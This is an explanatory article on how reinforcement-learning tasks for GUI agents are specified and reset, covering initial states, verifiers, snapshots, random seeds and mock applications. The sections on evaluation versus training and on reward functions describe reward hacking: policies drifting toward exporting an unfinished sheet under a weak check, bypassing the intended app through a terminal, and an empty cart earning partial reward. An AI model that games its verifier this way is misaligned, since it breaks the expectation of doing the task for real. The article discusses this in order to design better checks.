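# Reward specification and reproducible environments for training GUI agents

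## What must a training task for a GUI agent contain besides the prompt?

A GUI agent, often called a computer-use agent, is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that people use. Given an instruction in ordinary language, the agent looks at the screen, clicks and types until it finishes or gives up. One way to train such an agent is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and a training program makes the behaviour from high-scoring attempts more likely. Besides the written instruction, a task for this kind of training must specify the computer's state when an attempt begins, what the agent may do and for how long, and how a program will tell success from failure without a person watching.

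GUI agents work through the screen because an agent that can read a screen and move a mouse can in principle use any software a person can. Typed commands and calls from other programs are faster and give clearer feedback, and in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prefer them wherever software accepts them. But a lot of software accepts neither, including older systems in finance and healthcare and many closed-source applications.

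### What the agent sees and does

At each step, an agent receives an observation and returns an action. The observation is usually a screenshot. Some systems add the accessibility tree, a text listing of the elements on the screen with their names, positions and sizes. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop, supported both. The raw tree could reach millions of tokens, so *OSWorld* reduced it to a compact table before giving it to a model.

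Actions in OSWorld are short pieces of Python, such as `click(300, 540)` or `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')`, which the benchmark runs inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated on another computer. Xie and colleagues added three actions with no keyboard equivalent: WAIT, DONE for a finished task, and FAIL for a task the agent judges impossible.

Researchers model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, with a set of states S, a set of observations O, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the next state for each state and action, and a reward function R. The state is the full condition of the computer, including files on disk and settings in closed windows, and the observation is the part that reaches the agent. The difference matters because a spreadsheet can look right on the screen while the file on disk still holds the old numbers. The next state is also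 partly random, as Hu and colleagues note, because pages load late and interfaces redraw at varying speeds.

### Reinforcement learning in plain words

The agent's policy, usually written π(aₜ | Hₜ), is its rule for choosing the next action aₜ from Hₜ, the history of observations and actions up to step t. In current systems the policy is a large model that reads both text and images, so changing the policy means changing the model's weights. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the initial state to the stop. When it ends, a verifier applies the success criterion and returns a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. In the policy update, the training algorithm then makes the actions in higher-scoring rollouts more probable and those in lower-scoring ones less probable. The cycle repeats with the changed model.

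The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. GUI tasks typically give a reward only at the end. If that reward is all-or-nothing and γ is 1, J is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. Training therefore optimises acceptance by the verifier, and the designer's intent affects the result only as far as the verifier captures it.

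A single reward at the end of a long attempt gives an agent little information. Hu and colleagues estimate that realistic GUI rollouts take 50 to 200 steps, with no signal about which steps helped. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, noted that in tasks like booking a flight, a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence, and an agent that never happens upon a successful sequence stops learning.

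*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026), a project that generates training tasks for GUI agents automatically, drew 128 tasks for each policy update and kept 16 rollouts of each, for a total of 2,048 rollouts per update. These ran on a pool of 2,000 virtual machines. At that scale, no person can prepare each desktop beforehand or check each result afterwards, so the task must already contain every decision that a human supervisor would make on the spot.

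### The triple and the rest of the specification

Wang and colleagues define a training task as a triple (t, s, r). The instruction t is the sentence that the agent reads. The initial state s is a reproducible starting condition of the computer. The reward function r takes the state of the computer and returns a number between 0 and 1, and in training it runs on the final state of the rollout. Terminology varies, and Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups that sell training environments, use "environment" for the software and the available actions, and "task" for the prompt plus its grader.

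The prompt, initial state s and reward function have to fit each other. *We Spent a Year Building Verifiable Training Tasks for GUI Agents*, a blog post by Wang (2026) about the same project, lists what goes wrong when they are produced separately: the initial state may already satisfy the reward function, or it may make the task impossible. The CUA-Gym software therefore derives all three from one description. The initial state also affects how hard a task is. The project's imitation mail program always runs the same code, but it can start with an empty inbox, a few threads about a deadline, or a large backlog. "Reply to the latest message" is impossible with an empty inbox and might take some searching with a large backlog.

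A full task specification needs several more fields, and each of them can change what the agent learns or how it scores.

The first requirement besides the prompt is the interface, which determines what the agent can see. With the same instructions, initial states and checks, OpenAI's GPT-4V completed 5.26 percent of the OSWorld tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17 percent when it also received the accessibility tree. A success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with what the agent could see.

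A task must also define the agent's tools and permissions, including which applications it can open, whether it can reach the internet, and whether it may ask anybody a question. The CUA-Gym agents have an action for asking the user for clarification, but Wang and colleagues never use it in reinforcement learning, so an agent given a vague instruction during that training has to guess.

The step budget can affect how an agent learns to act. Xie and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps, Wang and colleagues after 100 turns. In the CUA-Gym runs, the agent could put several actions into one turn, and the limit counted turns. During training, the average rose from about one action per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9, and rollouts became 33 to 45 percent shorter at the same level of success. Nobody had set out to teach this, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to the budget, since rollouts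 that finish in time earn more reward than those that run out of turns. This explanation seems plausible, but it rests on training curves and sample rollouts rather than a controlled comparison. A time limit serves a related purpose. A single GUI step can take from half a second to two seconds, according to Hu and colleagues, so a hundred steps may take more than three minutes, not counting the model's inference time.

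The stopping rule determines when the verifier runs and occasionally what counts as success. OSWorld contains 30 impossible tasks, which depend on features that the software has dropped or never had. The agent earns its reward on these tasks by choosing FAIL, so the stopping rule must let it stop and declare failure.

Finally, a task must include a way to reset the environment. After each CUA-Gym rollout, the virtual machine returns to a clean snapshot (a saved copy of the whole machine) before another rollout can use it.

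Much of this is stored in one configuration file per task. The CUA-Gym files follow the OSWorld format and specify the virtual machine image, the snapshot, the observation type, the maximum number of steps and the scripts that compute the reward.

### Why mathematics and coding need less

A mathematics problem for reinforcement learning consists of a question and a checkable answer. It has no initial state to set up or reset, so no earlier attempt can leave behind files that affect a later one. Barber and Denain note that most mathematics tasks need no environment because the model uses no tools.

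Coding tasks fall somewhere in between. They need a software project at a fixed version and a machine to run it on, but programmers have already written automatic tests for many public projects, and a training program can use these as the reward. According to Wang, graphical applications have no equivalent stock of ready-made tasks and no test runner, and real services require accounts and impose rate limits and terms of use.

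An initial state and a check add hours of work to each task. Xie and colleagues spent about 1,800 hours on OSWorld's 369 tasks, or roughly five hours each, including about one hour to set up the initial state and two to write and examine the check. Wang's PhD-level experts each produced three to five verified tasks per working day. Some of this work can be shared across tasks, since one imitation spreadsheet program can support hundreds of them, whereas a coding environment often supports only one. Even OSWorld's 369 tasks use only 302 initial states and 134 distinct evaluation functions.

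### One task, written out

In a small office task, a workbook is open with ten amounts in cells B2 to B11 that sum to 1,240.50. The agent receives the prompt "Put the total of the amounts in B12 and export the sheet as expenses.pdf to the Desktop". A specification for this task could contain the following.

| Field | Content for the expenses task |
|---|---|
| Instruction (t) | "Put the total of the amounts in B12 and export the sheet as expenses.pdf to the Desktop" |
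| Initial state (s) | Workbook open in LibreOffice Calc; ten amounts in B2:B11; B12 empty; no expenses.pdf on the Desktop |
| Screen | One screenshot after each turn; no accessibility tree |
| Actions | Mouse, keyboard, scrolling, waiting, declaring the task finished or impossible |
| Tools and permissions | Calc and its file dialogs; no terminal, no internet, no user to ask |
| Budget | 30 turns and ten minutes, whichever runs out first |
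| Stopping rule | The agent's declaration, or the end of the budget |
| Success criterion (in r) | B12 holds a formula that sums B2:B11 and gives 1,240.50; expenses.pdf is on the Desktop and shows the sheet with that total |
| Reset | Restore the snapshot: B12 empty again, the PDF gone |

Most of the details in the table are mundane, and a person who received this instruction from a colleague would fill them all in without noticing. A training task has to specify even the absence of an old PDF, because a file left over from last month could satisfy half of the success criterion before the agent acts. One CUA-Gym task that ends in a PDF export prevents this with a setup script that deletes any existing file with the target name.

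Two of the entries settle questions on which reasonable people could disagree, and the prompt does not help with either.

The table requires the total in B12 to be a formula. An agent could add up the ten amounts itself and type 1240.50, and the sheet and the PDF would look exactly right. But if someone corrected one of the amounts next week, a formula would update and the typed number would not. The instruction never mentions a formula, though, so an agent that types the correct number has arguably done what it was told. A CUA-Gym task about employee numbers avoids this problem by naming the spreadsheet function in the instruction. Its reward function then checks the cells for that function, so correct-looking text typed by hand scores zero. The expenses instruction could avoid the problem too by adding "with a formula".

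The task must also specify whether the agent may use a terminal, the window in which a person types commands to the operating system. With a short script, the agent could write the formula into the file and produce the PDF without touching the spreadsheet's menus, and the end state might be identical. This would generally be acceptable in OSWorld, which includes the terminal among its applications and was designed to have tasks that span graphical and command-line work. But if the designer wants the agent to learn Calc, the terminal should be off limits, because a rollout through it earns the same reward and teaches nothing about Calc. Leaving "terminal" off the list of actions is not enough, since an agent with only a keyboard can open one on a standard Ubuntu desktop by pressing Ctrl+Alt+T. The designer has to remove the terminal from the machine or block it there. Agents probably would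 use the terminal if they could, since the 2024 models tested in OSWorld tended to do better on tasks close to the command line than on spreadsheets and documents.

### From small web pages to large training sets

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built a platform on which agents carried out web tasks using low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Because live websites change from day to day, they recorded web traffic and replayed it as an offline approximation of each site. They trained agents through both imitation of human demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The same line of work produced MiniWoB and its extension MiniWoB++, which Liu and colleagues used in their 2018 paper. Both consist of small artificial web pages with built-in rewards. These pages are easy to reset and check, but agents trained on them generalised poorly and often overfitted to particular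 page layouts.

Once language models could read screenshots and follow open-ended instructions, researchers moved to realistic software. WebArena (2023) offered 812 tasks on copies of websites. OSWorld followed in 2024, as did AndroidWorld for phones. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) credits these two as the first benchmarks to include a real computer or mobile operating system. The best model in the original OSWorld paper completed 12.24 percent of the tasks, while students who had not seen them before completed 72.36 percent. By May 2026, the top score in a comparison by Wang and colleagues was 78.7 percent, on a revised version of OSWorld.

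A few hundred handmade tasks are enough to evaluate an agent, but that is a small number for training. The training sets that Wang and colleagues compare range from 600 to 17,000 tasks. Their own has 32,112, across 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications, and they called it the largest open collection of its kind at the time.

### Evaluation tasks and training tasks

Training tasks and benchmark items can have the same format. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept their format compatible with OSWorld, so any CUA-Gym task can serve as a benchmark item. One employee of an environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

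Evaluation and training use tasks very differently. An evaluation runs a finished model on each task once or a few times and doesn't change the model. Training repeats tasks many more times. The reported CUA-Gym schedule of 1,000 updates over 10,858 training tasks works out to about 190 rollouts per task if sampling is even. After each update, the next rollouts come from a policy that has already shifted towards whatever earned reward before.

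Suppose the check for the expenses task only tests whether expenses.pdf exists. In an evaluation, this wrongly passes the few agents that exported the sheet with an incorrect total, but someone can later repair the check and rescore the recorded end states. In training, rollouts that skip the total get the same reward as rollouts that complete the task, and they are less likely to run out of budget because they are shorter. The policy therefore drifts towards exporting an unfinished sheet, and repairing the check afterwards does not undo the change in the weights. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently put resistance to this kind of exploitation first among the qualities of a good environment. One of them said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked".

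A check that is good enough for evaluating an agent may not be good enough for training one. Two people who had not written the task tried out each OSWorld task, and the project spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of repairs. The people and models attempting the tasks were not trying to exploit the checks, and the models had never been trained against them. Xie and colleagues expected more deliberate attacks to reveal further errors.

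A checker that wrongly rejects an agent's work also has different effects in evaluation and training. In an evaluation with an unannounced formula requirement, an agent that types 1240.50 fails and never finds out why. In training, if some rollouts use a formula and others type the number, only the former earn the reward, and the policy learns to treat "total" as "formula". That happens to be a good habit for spreadsheets, but the policy would learn a bad habit just as readily if the unstated requirement were a quirk of the checking script. The policy learns the requirement only if the rollouts differ in what the agent did. If one of the sixteen earns a higher reward because it began with a leftover PDF on the Desktop, the update reinforces actions that had nothing to do with that reward.

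## How does every attempt start from the same state?

Before each rollout, the training program has to put a computer into the task's initial state, and afterwards it has to undo whatever the agent did. The full cycle has six steps: restore a snapshot or start a container, run a setup script, wait until the interface is ready, confirm the state, run the agent, and reset. A container is an isolated bundle of programs and files that shares the core of its host's operating system.

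### From snapshot to first action

Xie and colleagues divide the setup of an OSWorld task into three stages. First, the software starts the virtual machine and reverts it to a snapshot that holds the general system settings. Next, the host computer downloads the task's files and passes them to the virtual machine over a local connection, and the software opens them. Finally, the software runs any commands needed to bring an application to a particular point, such as moving an open slide deck to page five. The second and third stages are optional.

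The later stages exist because people rarely ask for help at a freshly started computer. They ask halfway through a job, with several windows open, or just after a crash, and Xie and colleagues wanted tasks to start in those situations. One of their tasks asks the agent to update a bookkeeping sheet from a folder of receipts. Its configuration file lists typed setup steps that download the workbook and the receipt images to stated paths, then open the workbook. For the expenses task, a setup in this format would need only two steps.

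```json
"config": [
  {"type": "download",
   "parameters": {"files": [{"path": "/home/user/Desktop/expenses.xlsx", "url": "..."}]}},
  {"type": "open",
   "parameters": {"path": "/home/user/Desktop/expenses.xlsx"}}
]
```

Nothing here deletes an old expenses.pdf, because the snapshot should not contain one.

An "open" command returns before the application has finished loading, so the program must wait. The simplest method is a fixed pause. The example commands in the guide to running OSWorld pause for three seconds after every agent action, which wastes time on a quick click and may be too short for a document that loads slowly. The program can also watch the screen. *ANDROIDWORLD* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025), a set of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, includes an optional setting that delays the observation until the interface elements seem to have stopped changing.

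It is hard to confirm that a restored environment matches its starting state. *OS-Wizard* (2026), a system that explores specialised software to collect training data, compares each recovered screen with a recorded screenshot, measuring visual similarity rather than requiring identical pixels. This catches a missing window but not a wrong number in a file on disk. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a wider set of checks: the services behind the application must respond, a screenshot must succeed, and separate tests compare both the observations and the verifier's results before and after a restoration. As the paper points out, even these checks do not prove that two states are identical. They also cannot guarantee that the environment will behave the same way afterwards if outside services are involved. Running the verifier once before the agent starts adds little work,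 and a reward above zero at that point means something is wrong.

Graphics state can also be hard to restore. *OS-Wizard* could not reliably restore the state of QXL, a simulated graphics card, from virtual machine snapshots, so it used a display that exists only in memory. Containers can have a related problem if an application draws its windows through the host's display server. The window positions and clipboard are then stored outside the container, so restoring the application alone can leave it inconsistent with its desktop. *BunshinRL* (2026) avoids this by running the whole display system inside each container.

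After the rollout, the program restores the snapshot again. This usually works. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested the 368 public OSWorld tasks and found 13 whose evaluators gave inconsistent verdicts after a snapshot reset, typically because they depended on files that the snapshot did not restore. It dropped those tasks. Leftover state can also build up during long training runs. *ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a training framework that runs dozens of Android emulators in parallel, restarts the containers periodically to prevent this. It also keeps a queue of spare emulators, and when one stalls or crashes, it moves the task to a healthy one.

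### Why not one snapshot per task?

A designer could open the expenses workbook by hand, save a snapshot, and skip the script. Designers usually share one snapshot across tasks and write a script for each task instead, mostly for practical reasons.

Storage is the obvious difficulty in saving starting states, though probably not the most important. *OSGym* (2025), a system for running many desktops at once, gives each virtual machine a 24 GB disk. At that size, a full copy for each of OSWorld's 302 initial states would take about 7 TB, and one for each of CUA-Gym's 32,112 tasks about 770 TB. But modern file systems can greatly reduce these totals by storing copies as differences from a common original.

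Easier maintenance is a more important reason to share one snapshot across tasks and use scripts for the task-specific setup. If LibreOffice needs an upgrade or somebody finds a bad setting in the image, the designer rebuilds the shared snapshot once and reruns the scripts. With one snapshot per task, the same repair means rebuilding hundreds or thousands of them. Reviewers can also read a script to see what it does, and a script can write ten new amounts into the workbook on each run, while a snapshot always restores the same ten. The drawback is that the script must run before every rollout, and setup can fail at any download or application launch.

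Saving snapshots is more worthwhile for states that take a long time to reach. *OS-Wizard* saves snapshots at selected points in its exploration and reaches any other point by loading the nearest earlier snapshot and replaying the few actions in between. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* saves running containers, including the browser's memory, between agent actions. It then starts several rollouts from one saved point without repeating the earlier steps. Open network connections are lost when a container is restored, so each copy opens new ones.

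### AndroidWorld's random parameters

In OSWorld, a setup script prepares the same files each time. An AndroidWorld task is instead a template with blanks, such as "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}". Each task is a small program with separate parts that draw values for the blanks, prepare the phone, check success and clean up.

For the text message task, the program draws a phone number and a message from a random number generator with a known seed. It clears the phone's message database and gives the agent the instruction with the number and message filled in. When the agent stops, the program checks the database for a message with that number and text. Tear-down then clears the database again. The first clearing is still needed in case an earlier attempt crashed before tear-down.

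The same parameters shape the instruction, the initial state and the check, which keeps the three consistent. Filling in parameters is not enough, though, because many AndroidWorld setups also add decoy files or expenses that the agent should leave alone, and a badly chosen decoy can change the correct answer. If the task is to list the events on a certain date, a random extra event on that date would make the expected answer wrong. Rawles and colleagues therefore attach exclusion conditions to such tasks, so that the generator doesn't place decoys on that date.

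Every attempt can start from the same state because the chosen apps all work without a login and store their data on the phone, where a script can read and reset it. This restriction excludes much of what people do on their phones.

### What still varies

Restoring a snapshot returns one machine to a saved state, but the clock keeps running and the snapshot doesn't cover the network. The usual sources of variation, and a remedy for each, are as follows.

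| Source | What can go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and time zone | "Delete this Friday's events" refers to a new date each week | Set both before every attempt; Rawles and colleagues reset the phone to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 |
| Random seeds | Generated names, files and amounts differ between runs | Store the seed with the task and draw every random value from it |
| Network content | A price changes, or a website blocks the machine | Use a local copy of the site, or drop the task |
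| Software updates | A button moves or a menu item disappears | Turn updates off and fix the versions; Rawles and colleagues fix Android 13 and one version of each app |
| Pop-ups | A dialog covers the button that the agent needs | Silence notifications through the operating system |
| Rendering delay | The screenshot shows a half-drawn window | Wait until the interface stops changing |
| Leftovers | An old file satisfies part of the success criterion | Restore the snapshot, clean up before and after, restart the machine periodically |
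| Shared accounts | One rollout deletes the note that another is looking for | Give each rollout its own account, or keep the data on the device |

The network is the source of variation that designers most often fail to control. Eight OSWorld tasks use Google Drive, and according to the OSWorld guide they may not initialise even when the user follows the instructions, because Google reacts to new locations, new devices and anything that looks like a bot. The maintainers accept results on either all 369 tasks or the 361 that don't use Google Drive, provided the report states which. Zhou and colleagues removed 55 tasks that needed an authenticated proxy or a gated website. Together with the reset failures, this left only 16 of the 46 Chrome tasks but every LibreOffice Calc task, so an agent trained on the remaining tasks will get much less practice with the web than with spreadsheets. One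 response is to use mock applications, which imitate a website on a machine that the designer controls.

Mobile apps add the problem of state stored on servers the experimenter doesn't control. *UINavBench*, by Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues, ran 116 tasks across 36 apps on physical Apple devices, including commercial apps such as Amazon, Spotify and TikTok. Before an episode, the system installs the apps, sets up the accounts and adds any data the task needs, such as a note about concerts for the task "Delete my note about concerts."

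Agrawal and colleagues sort tasks by the changes the agent leaves behind. Navigation and search need no cleanup, if one ignores their effect on advertising and recommendations. A new alarm changes only the device, so resetting the device removes it. A note in a cloud account is stored remotely and survives the reset. Following a podcast channel also makes a remote change, which other people may see. For both kinds of remote change, a script operates the app after the episode to undo what the agent did. They exclude tasks that require payment, a camera or physical hardware such as a smart vacuum, and tasks whose effects are hard to reverse.

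Some actions have effects that are too small to notice in one run but add up over many. Playing a song once on a streaming service is harmless, but a large benchmark that keeps playing it can raise the song's popularity. Training would make this worse because it involves many more repetitions.

### Why rollouts of one task need the same start

Many training methods for GUI agents, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compare several rollouts of one task. In the simplest version, each rollout's score for the policy update is its reward minus the group's average:

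Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and G is the number of rollouts. A positive Aᵢ makes the actions in that rollout more probable. The average reward serves as a measure of how hard the task is, which only makes sense if the task was equally hard in every rollout in the group.

Suppose the agent completes the expenses task 80 percent of the time from a clean desktop but only 20 percent of the time when an update dialog covers the sheet. If half the rollouts in a group start with the dialog, the average reward is about 0.5. Relative to that average, rollouts from a clean desktop score +0.3 on average and the others −0.3. The starting state causes this difference, but the policy update reinforces the agent's actions as if they had caused it.

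Differences in starting state mostly add noise rather than a consistent bias, because a clean start raises the score of good and bad actions alike. The noise would average out over enough rollouts, but GUI rollouts are slow and expensive, so training can use only a limited number. Rewards within a group can also differ without showing which actions are better, as when success depends only on whether a dialog was open at the start.

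Every attempt starts from the same state if each gets an exact copy of it. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone environment, stores its full state as structured text, so a program can restore it exactly or fork it, which means running several rollouts separately from one saved point. The rollouts will still differ because the model samples its actions at random. The training algorithm needs this variation because it works by comparing rollouts.

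### Variation that can be replayed

Attempts can vary and still be reproducible. If a program draws the pop-ups, file names and window positions from a stored seed, anyone with the seed can recreate that exact attempt. In the benchmark *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), each of the 1,800 tasks has a fixed seed that determines all the data on its imitation websites, including user profiles and messages. The sites are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. For training, it makes sense to use one seed for all rollouts in a group and a new seed for the next group.

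Agents need varied starting states. Xie and colleagues took 28 OSWorld tasks on which an agent succeeded 50.79 percent of the time and changed the window layout at the start, leaving the files and instructions the same. According to their chart, success fell to 36.5 percent when they moved the window, 25.39 percent when they cluttered the screen with other software and 15.04 percent when they shrank the window to its minimum size. Their text describes drops of 60 and even 80 percent, which do not match these values.

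Rawles and colleagues measured the effect of task parameters more directly. The same agent, based on GPT-4 Turbo, completed 27.6, 26.3 and 33.2 percent of the AndroidWorld tasks under three seeds. The lowest and highest results differ by about eight tasks out of 116. Switching to a different phone model with an older version of Android gave 28.4 percent, which is within the range of the seeds.

They then ran two sets of 20 trials on each of five tasks, one with fixed parameters and one with parameters that changed between trials. With fixed parameters, the agent never managed to add an expense or edit a note. With changing parameters it sometimes did, and the difference was statistically significant for these two tasks. In the expense task, the difference arose because the app shows its categories in a row that scrolls sideways. The agent could select "Housing", which was visible, but never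 found "Food", which was off the screen.

In reinforcement learning, a seed that selects "Food" would give this agent zero reward every time and so nothing to learn from, while other seeds would let it practise the rest of the task. The results also varied between trials with identical parameters, which Rawles and colleagues attributed to the model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* uses deterministic websites but has the same limitation with commercial agents, because the companies' servers may not return the same answer twice.

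*ENVS* goes further and disturbs the agent during the attempt. Its OSWorld-Noisy benchmark keeps the OSWorld tasks and evaluators but adds interruptions from a library of 153 generators. Of these, 45 imitate a second person working in other applications, such as by typing notes or browsing folders. Another 99 produce notifications, dialogs and similar distractions, and nine push, shrink or partly cover the agent's own window. Interruptions never type or click in windows they did not open or touch files that the evaluator reads, and the agent can always recover in a few actions.

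Zhou and colleagues reserve 24 generators for evaluation. Each evaluation task has one interruption at a time fixed in advance, so every model sees the same dialog at the same step. In training, the number of interruptions rises with the agent's recent success on the task, with none when the success rate is below 10 percent and three to five when it is above 50 percent. During online reinforcement learning, all rollouts in a group share one interruption schedule, for the reason given above.

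They compared two ways of training UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an existing GUI model. One was ARPO, a form of GRPO that also reuses earlier successes. The other was their own method, also called ENVS, which searches for successful rollouts in live virtual machines and then trains the model to imitate them. A task counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The results on 300 tasks, in percent, were:

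| Training | Tested without interruptions | Tested with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.7 | 20.3 |
| ARPO, no interruptions | 26.7 | 23.7 |
| ARPO, with interruptions | 22.3 | 21.7 |
| ENVS, no interruptions | 30.3 | 28.3 |
| ENVS, with interruptions | 29.0 | 29.0 |

These results are weak evidence that training with interruptions teaches an agent to cope with them, although ENVS did best in both conditions. When tested with interruptions, the ENVS model trained with them beat the one trained without them by 0.7 points, or about two tasks in 300. ARPO did worse when trained with interruptions, even on tests that included them. Most of the gains also came from the 86 training tasks. On the other 214, ENVS and ARPO each solved 5.1 percent when trained and tested with interruptions, up from 1.9 percent for the original model.

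The results were more encouraging on a separate test of whether a model refuses when it should. ENVS training without interruptions cut the score from 14.8 to 1.9 percent, while training with interruptions raised it to 16.7 percent. The interruptions may have protected an ability that narrower training damaged, though one benchmark is weak evidence.

### What resetting and parallel machines cost

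Preparing a machine takes much longer when it needs a full copy of its disk. *OSGym* uses copy-on-write, in which all machines share one disk image and each stores only the blocks it changes. This cut disk preparation from 30 seconds to 0.8 seconds and reduced physical disk use by 88 percent across 128 virtual machines. If each of the 2,048 rollouts in a CUA-Gym update needed a new disk, making full copies would take about 17 hours of machine time per update, while copy-on-write would take about 27 minutes.

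*TClone* (2026) applies copy-on-write to both the memory and the files of a running desktop, and finishes tasks sooner than systems that save and restore processes or clone whole virtual machines. When ENVS tries an alternative action during its search, it first replays all the earlier actions in a new virtual machine instead of copying the running one. This takes longer the later the branch occurs, but ENVS still used fewer GPU-hours than ARPO (138 versus 184 without interruptions, and 153 versus 192 with them) because it collects rollouts only once instead of repeatedly during training.

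The machines can be cheap to run. *OSGym* puts the cost of hosting one desktop as low as $0.23 a day, on a server with 88 processor cores and 768 GB of memory. At that price, a pool of 2,000 desktops like the one behind CUA-Gym would cost about $460 a day, though other projects may not be able to match it. AndroidWorld needs only 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk.

The graphics processors that run and train the model are the larger expense. A CUA-Gym training run of 1,000 updates took about five days and 23,040 GPU-hours for the smaller of two models, and 61,440 GPU-hours for the larger. On average, more than 75 percent of the virtual machines were busy. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the cost to rollouts and say the training hardware is comparatively idle while it waits for them. They also write that rollout latency is not the bottleneck, which is hard to reconcile with hardware waiting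 on rollouts.

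## Should agents train on real software or on copies of it?

Designers can train agents on real desktop programs such as LibreOffice, because restoring a snapshot resets them. CUA-Gym does this with 16 programs. The choice is harder for websites and mobile apps such as Gmail, which keep their data on a company's servers, where restoring a snapshot doesn't reset it. For these, an agent can train on the live service or on a mock application, a self-contained imitation that the designer can run, reset and inspect.

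Live websites are the most realistic place to train, but the designer can't reset or read their data. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an "Add to cart" button. The page may change after the click, but the screenshot doesn't confirm that the cart has the right item, quantity and discount.

A live site can also block the agent. Wu and colleagues tested agents on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. Some sites denied access or showed CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out) so often that the team kept only the nine most stable sites.

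### How a mock application works

CUA-Gym-Hub, the web part of CUA-Gym, consists of 94 mock applications, including imitations of chat, mail, project management, online shops, cloud consoles, medical records and government forms. Wang and colleagues chose them using an American classification of occupations and data on which software people use with AI. Each mock is a single-page application, meaning the browser loads one program that draws every screen. The average mock has about 6,000 lines of code and 15 screens. A structured record called the state holds all the data, such as the users, channels and messages of a chat program.

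Scripts control this state through four calls, which are the same in every mock.

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `POST /post` | Writes a state, merges changes into it, or resets it to the default data |
| `GET /go` | Returns the initial state, the current state and a list of differences |
| `GET /state` | Returns the current state alone |
| `POST /upload` | Adds files that the task needs, such as attachments |

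In one task, the agent has to turn the results of a poll in a chat channel into a slide deck. The setup script builds a workspace with ten users and the poll message, writes it as the initial state, and reads it back to check that it arrived. It then opens the chat page in Chrome and an empty presentation in LibreOffice.

The mock stores the initial and current states separately. The script that builds the golden state, the reference end state with the task done, uses an option that changes only the current state. Wang and colleagues warn their task-writing agents not to confuse this option with the one for setup. If the setup script wrote only to the current state, its changes would appear in the list of differences, and the checker could count them as the agent's work.

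Every call includes a session identifier. The training program generates a new one for each rollout and saves it in a file inside the virtual machine, so the setup script, the browser and the checker all use the same session. Many rollouts can then share one running mail program with their messages kept separate, which avoids the shared-account problem of live services. A session expires an hour after its last use.

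When the rollout ends, the checker retrieves the list of differences. Each entry gives the path of a changed field with its old and new values. A sample checker awards 0.25 if a channel's name has changed to "engineering" and another 0.25 if a message has appeared in that channel. The software leaves out fields that change when an agent only views something, such as the last-viewed time. It also marks a whole list as changed if any item in it differs, so that reordering items doesn't count as a partly correct edit. However, the sample checker looks up single items inside lists, which seems inconsistent with that rule.

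AI agents also build the mocks. One researches the real product and writes a specification, another writes the code, and a third clicks through every element in a browser and reports what doesn't work. They repeat this until no serious bugs remain. The tests mainly compare the mock with the specification and, where available, screenshots of the real product, so a mock can pass even if the first agent misunderstood how the product behaves.

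Wang and colleagues deliberately omit logins, connections to third-party services, network latency, rate limits and rare server failures from their mocks. They replace features that need an outside service, such as payments and push notifications, with stand-ins that always respond in the same way. An agent that trains only on these mocks never has to sign in again after a session expires, or work out whether a payment went through when the page froze. The mocks for public release also omit logos and brand colours for legal reasons.

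### Generating environments by the hundred

Each mock in CUA-Gym-Hub supports many tasks, whereas *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate small web application for every task. The tasks come from mini-apps, small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. First, an agent attempts the task in the real mini-app to record what the screens look like and how they follow one another, so the attempt need not succeed. A code-writing model then plans the files and writes them one by one, including a function that computes the reward from the application's stored data. Finally, the model reviews its own code and writes a browser test that performs the correct solution. If the application fails, the model tries again, up to a total of five attempts.

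An application built for one task can easily make that task trivial. If a food app sells only one burger, the agent can't order the wrong one. The instructions to the code-writing model therefore require at least three to five plausible wrong options wherever the agent has to choose.

Generating all 1,118 applications cost $302. About 17 percent of them never passed the checks, and Cao and colleagues kept the last version of each anyway, so that the tasks would match those used for training in the real apps. Their example of a reward function has a flaw, too. The task is to order a beef burger without onions, and the reward is

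r = α · [burger in cart] + (1 − α) · [no onion in cart]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With α = 0.5, an empty cart earns 0.5 before the agent has done anything.

*InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates whole websites from a short description, such as "online bookstore", and a screenshot of a real site whose style the new one should follow. A model first writes tasks that suit the site, then works out which data and functions the tasks need, and then writes the code together with tests. For example, if a task involves products under $50 and the catalogue has two, at $29.99 and $45.00, a test requires the search to return exactly those two. The model revises the code until the tests pass or it reaches a limit. Generating a website takes about 20 minutes and costs $1.93.

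Functions that no task needs go untested. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in these functions don't affect learning, because agents only visit the parts of a site that their tasks lead them to. That assumption seems less safe early in training, when agents still visit parts of the site that their tasks don't require.

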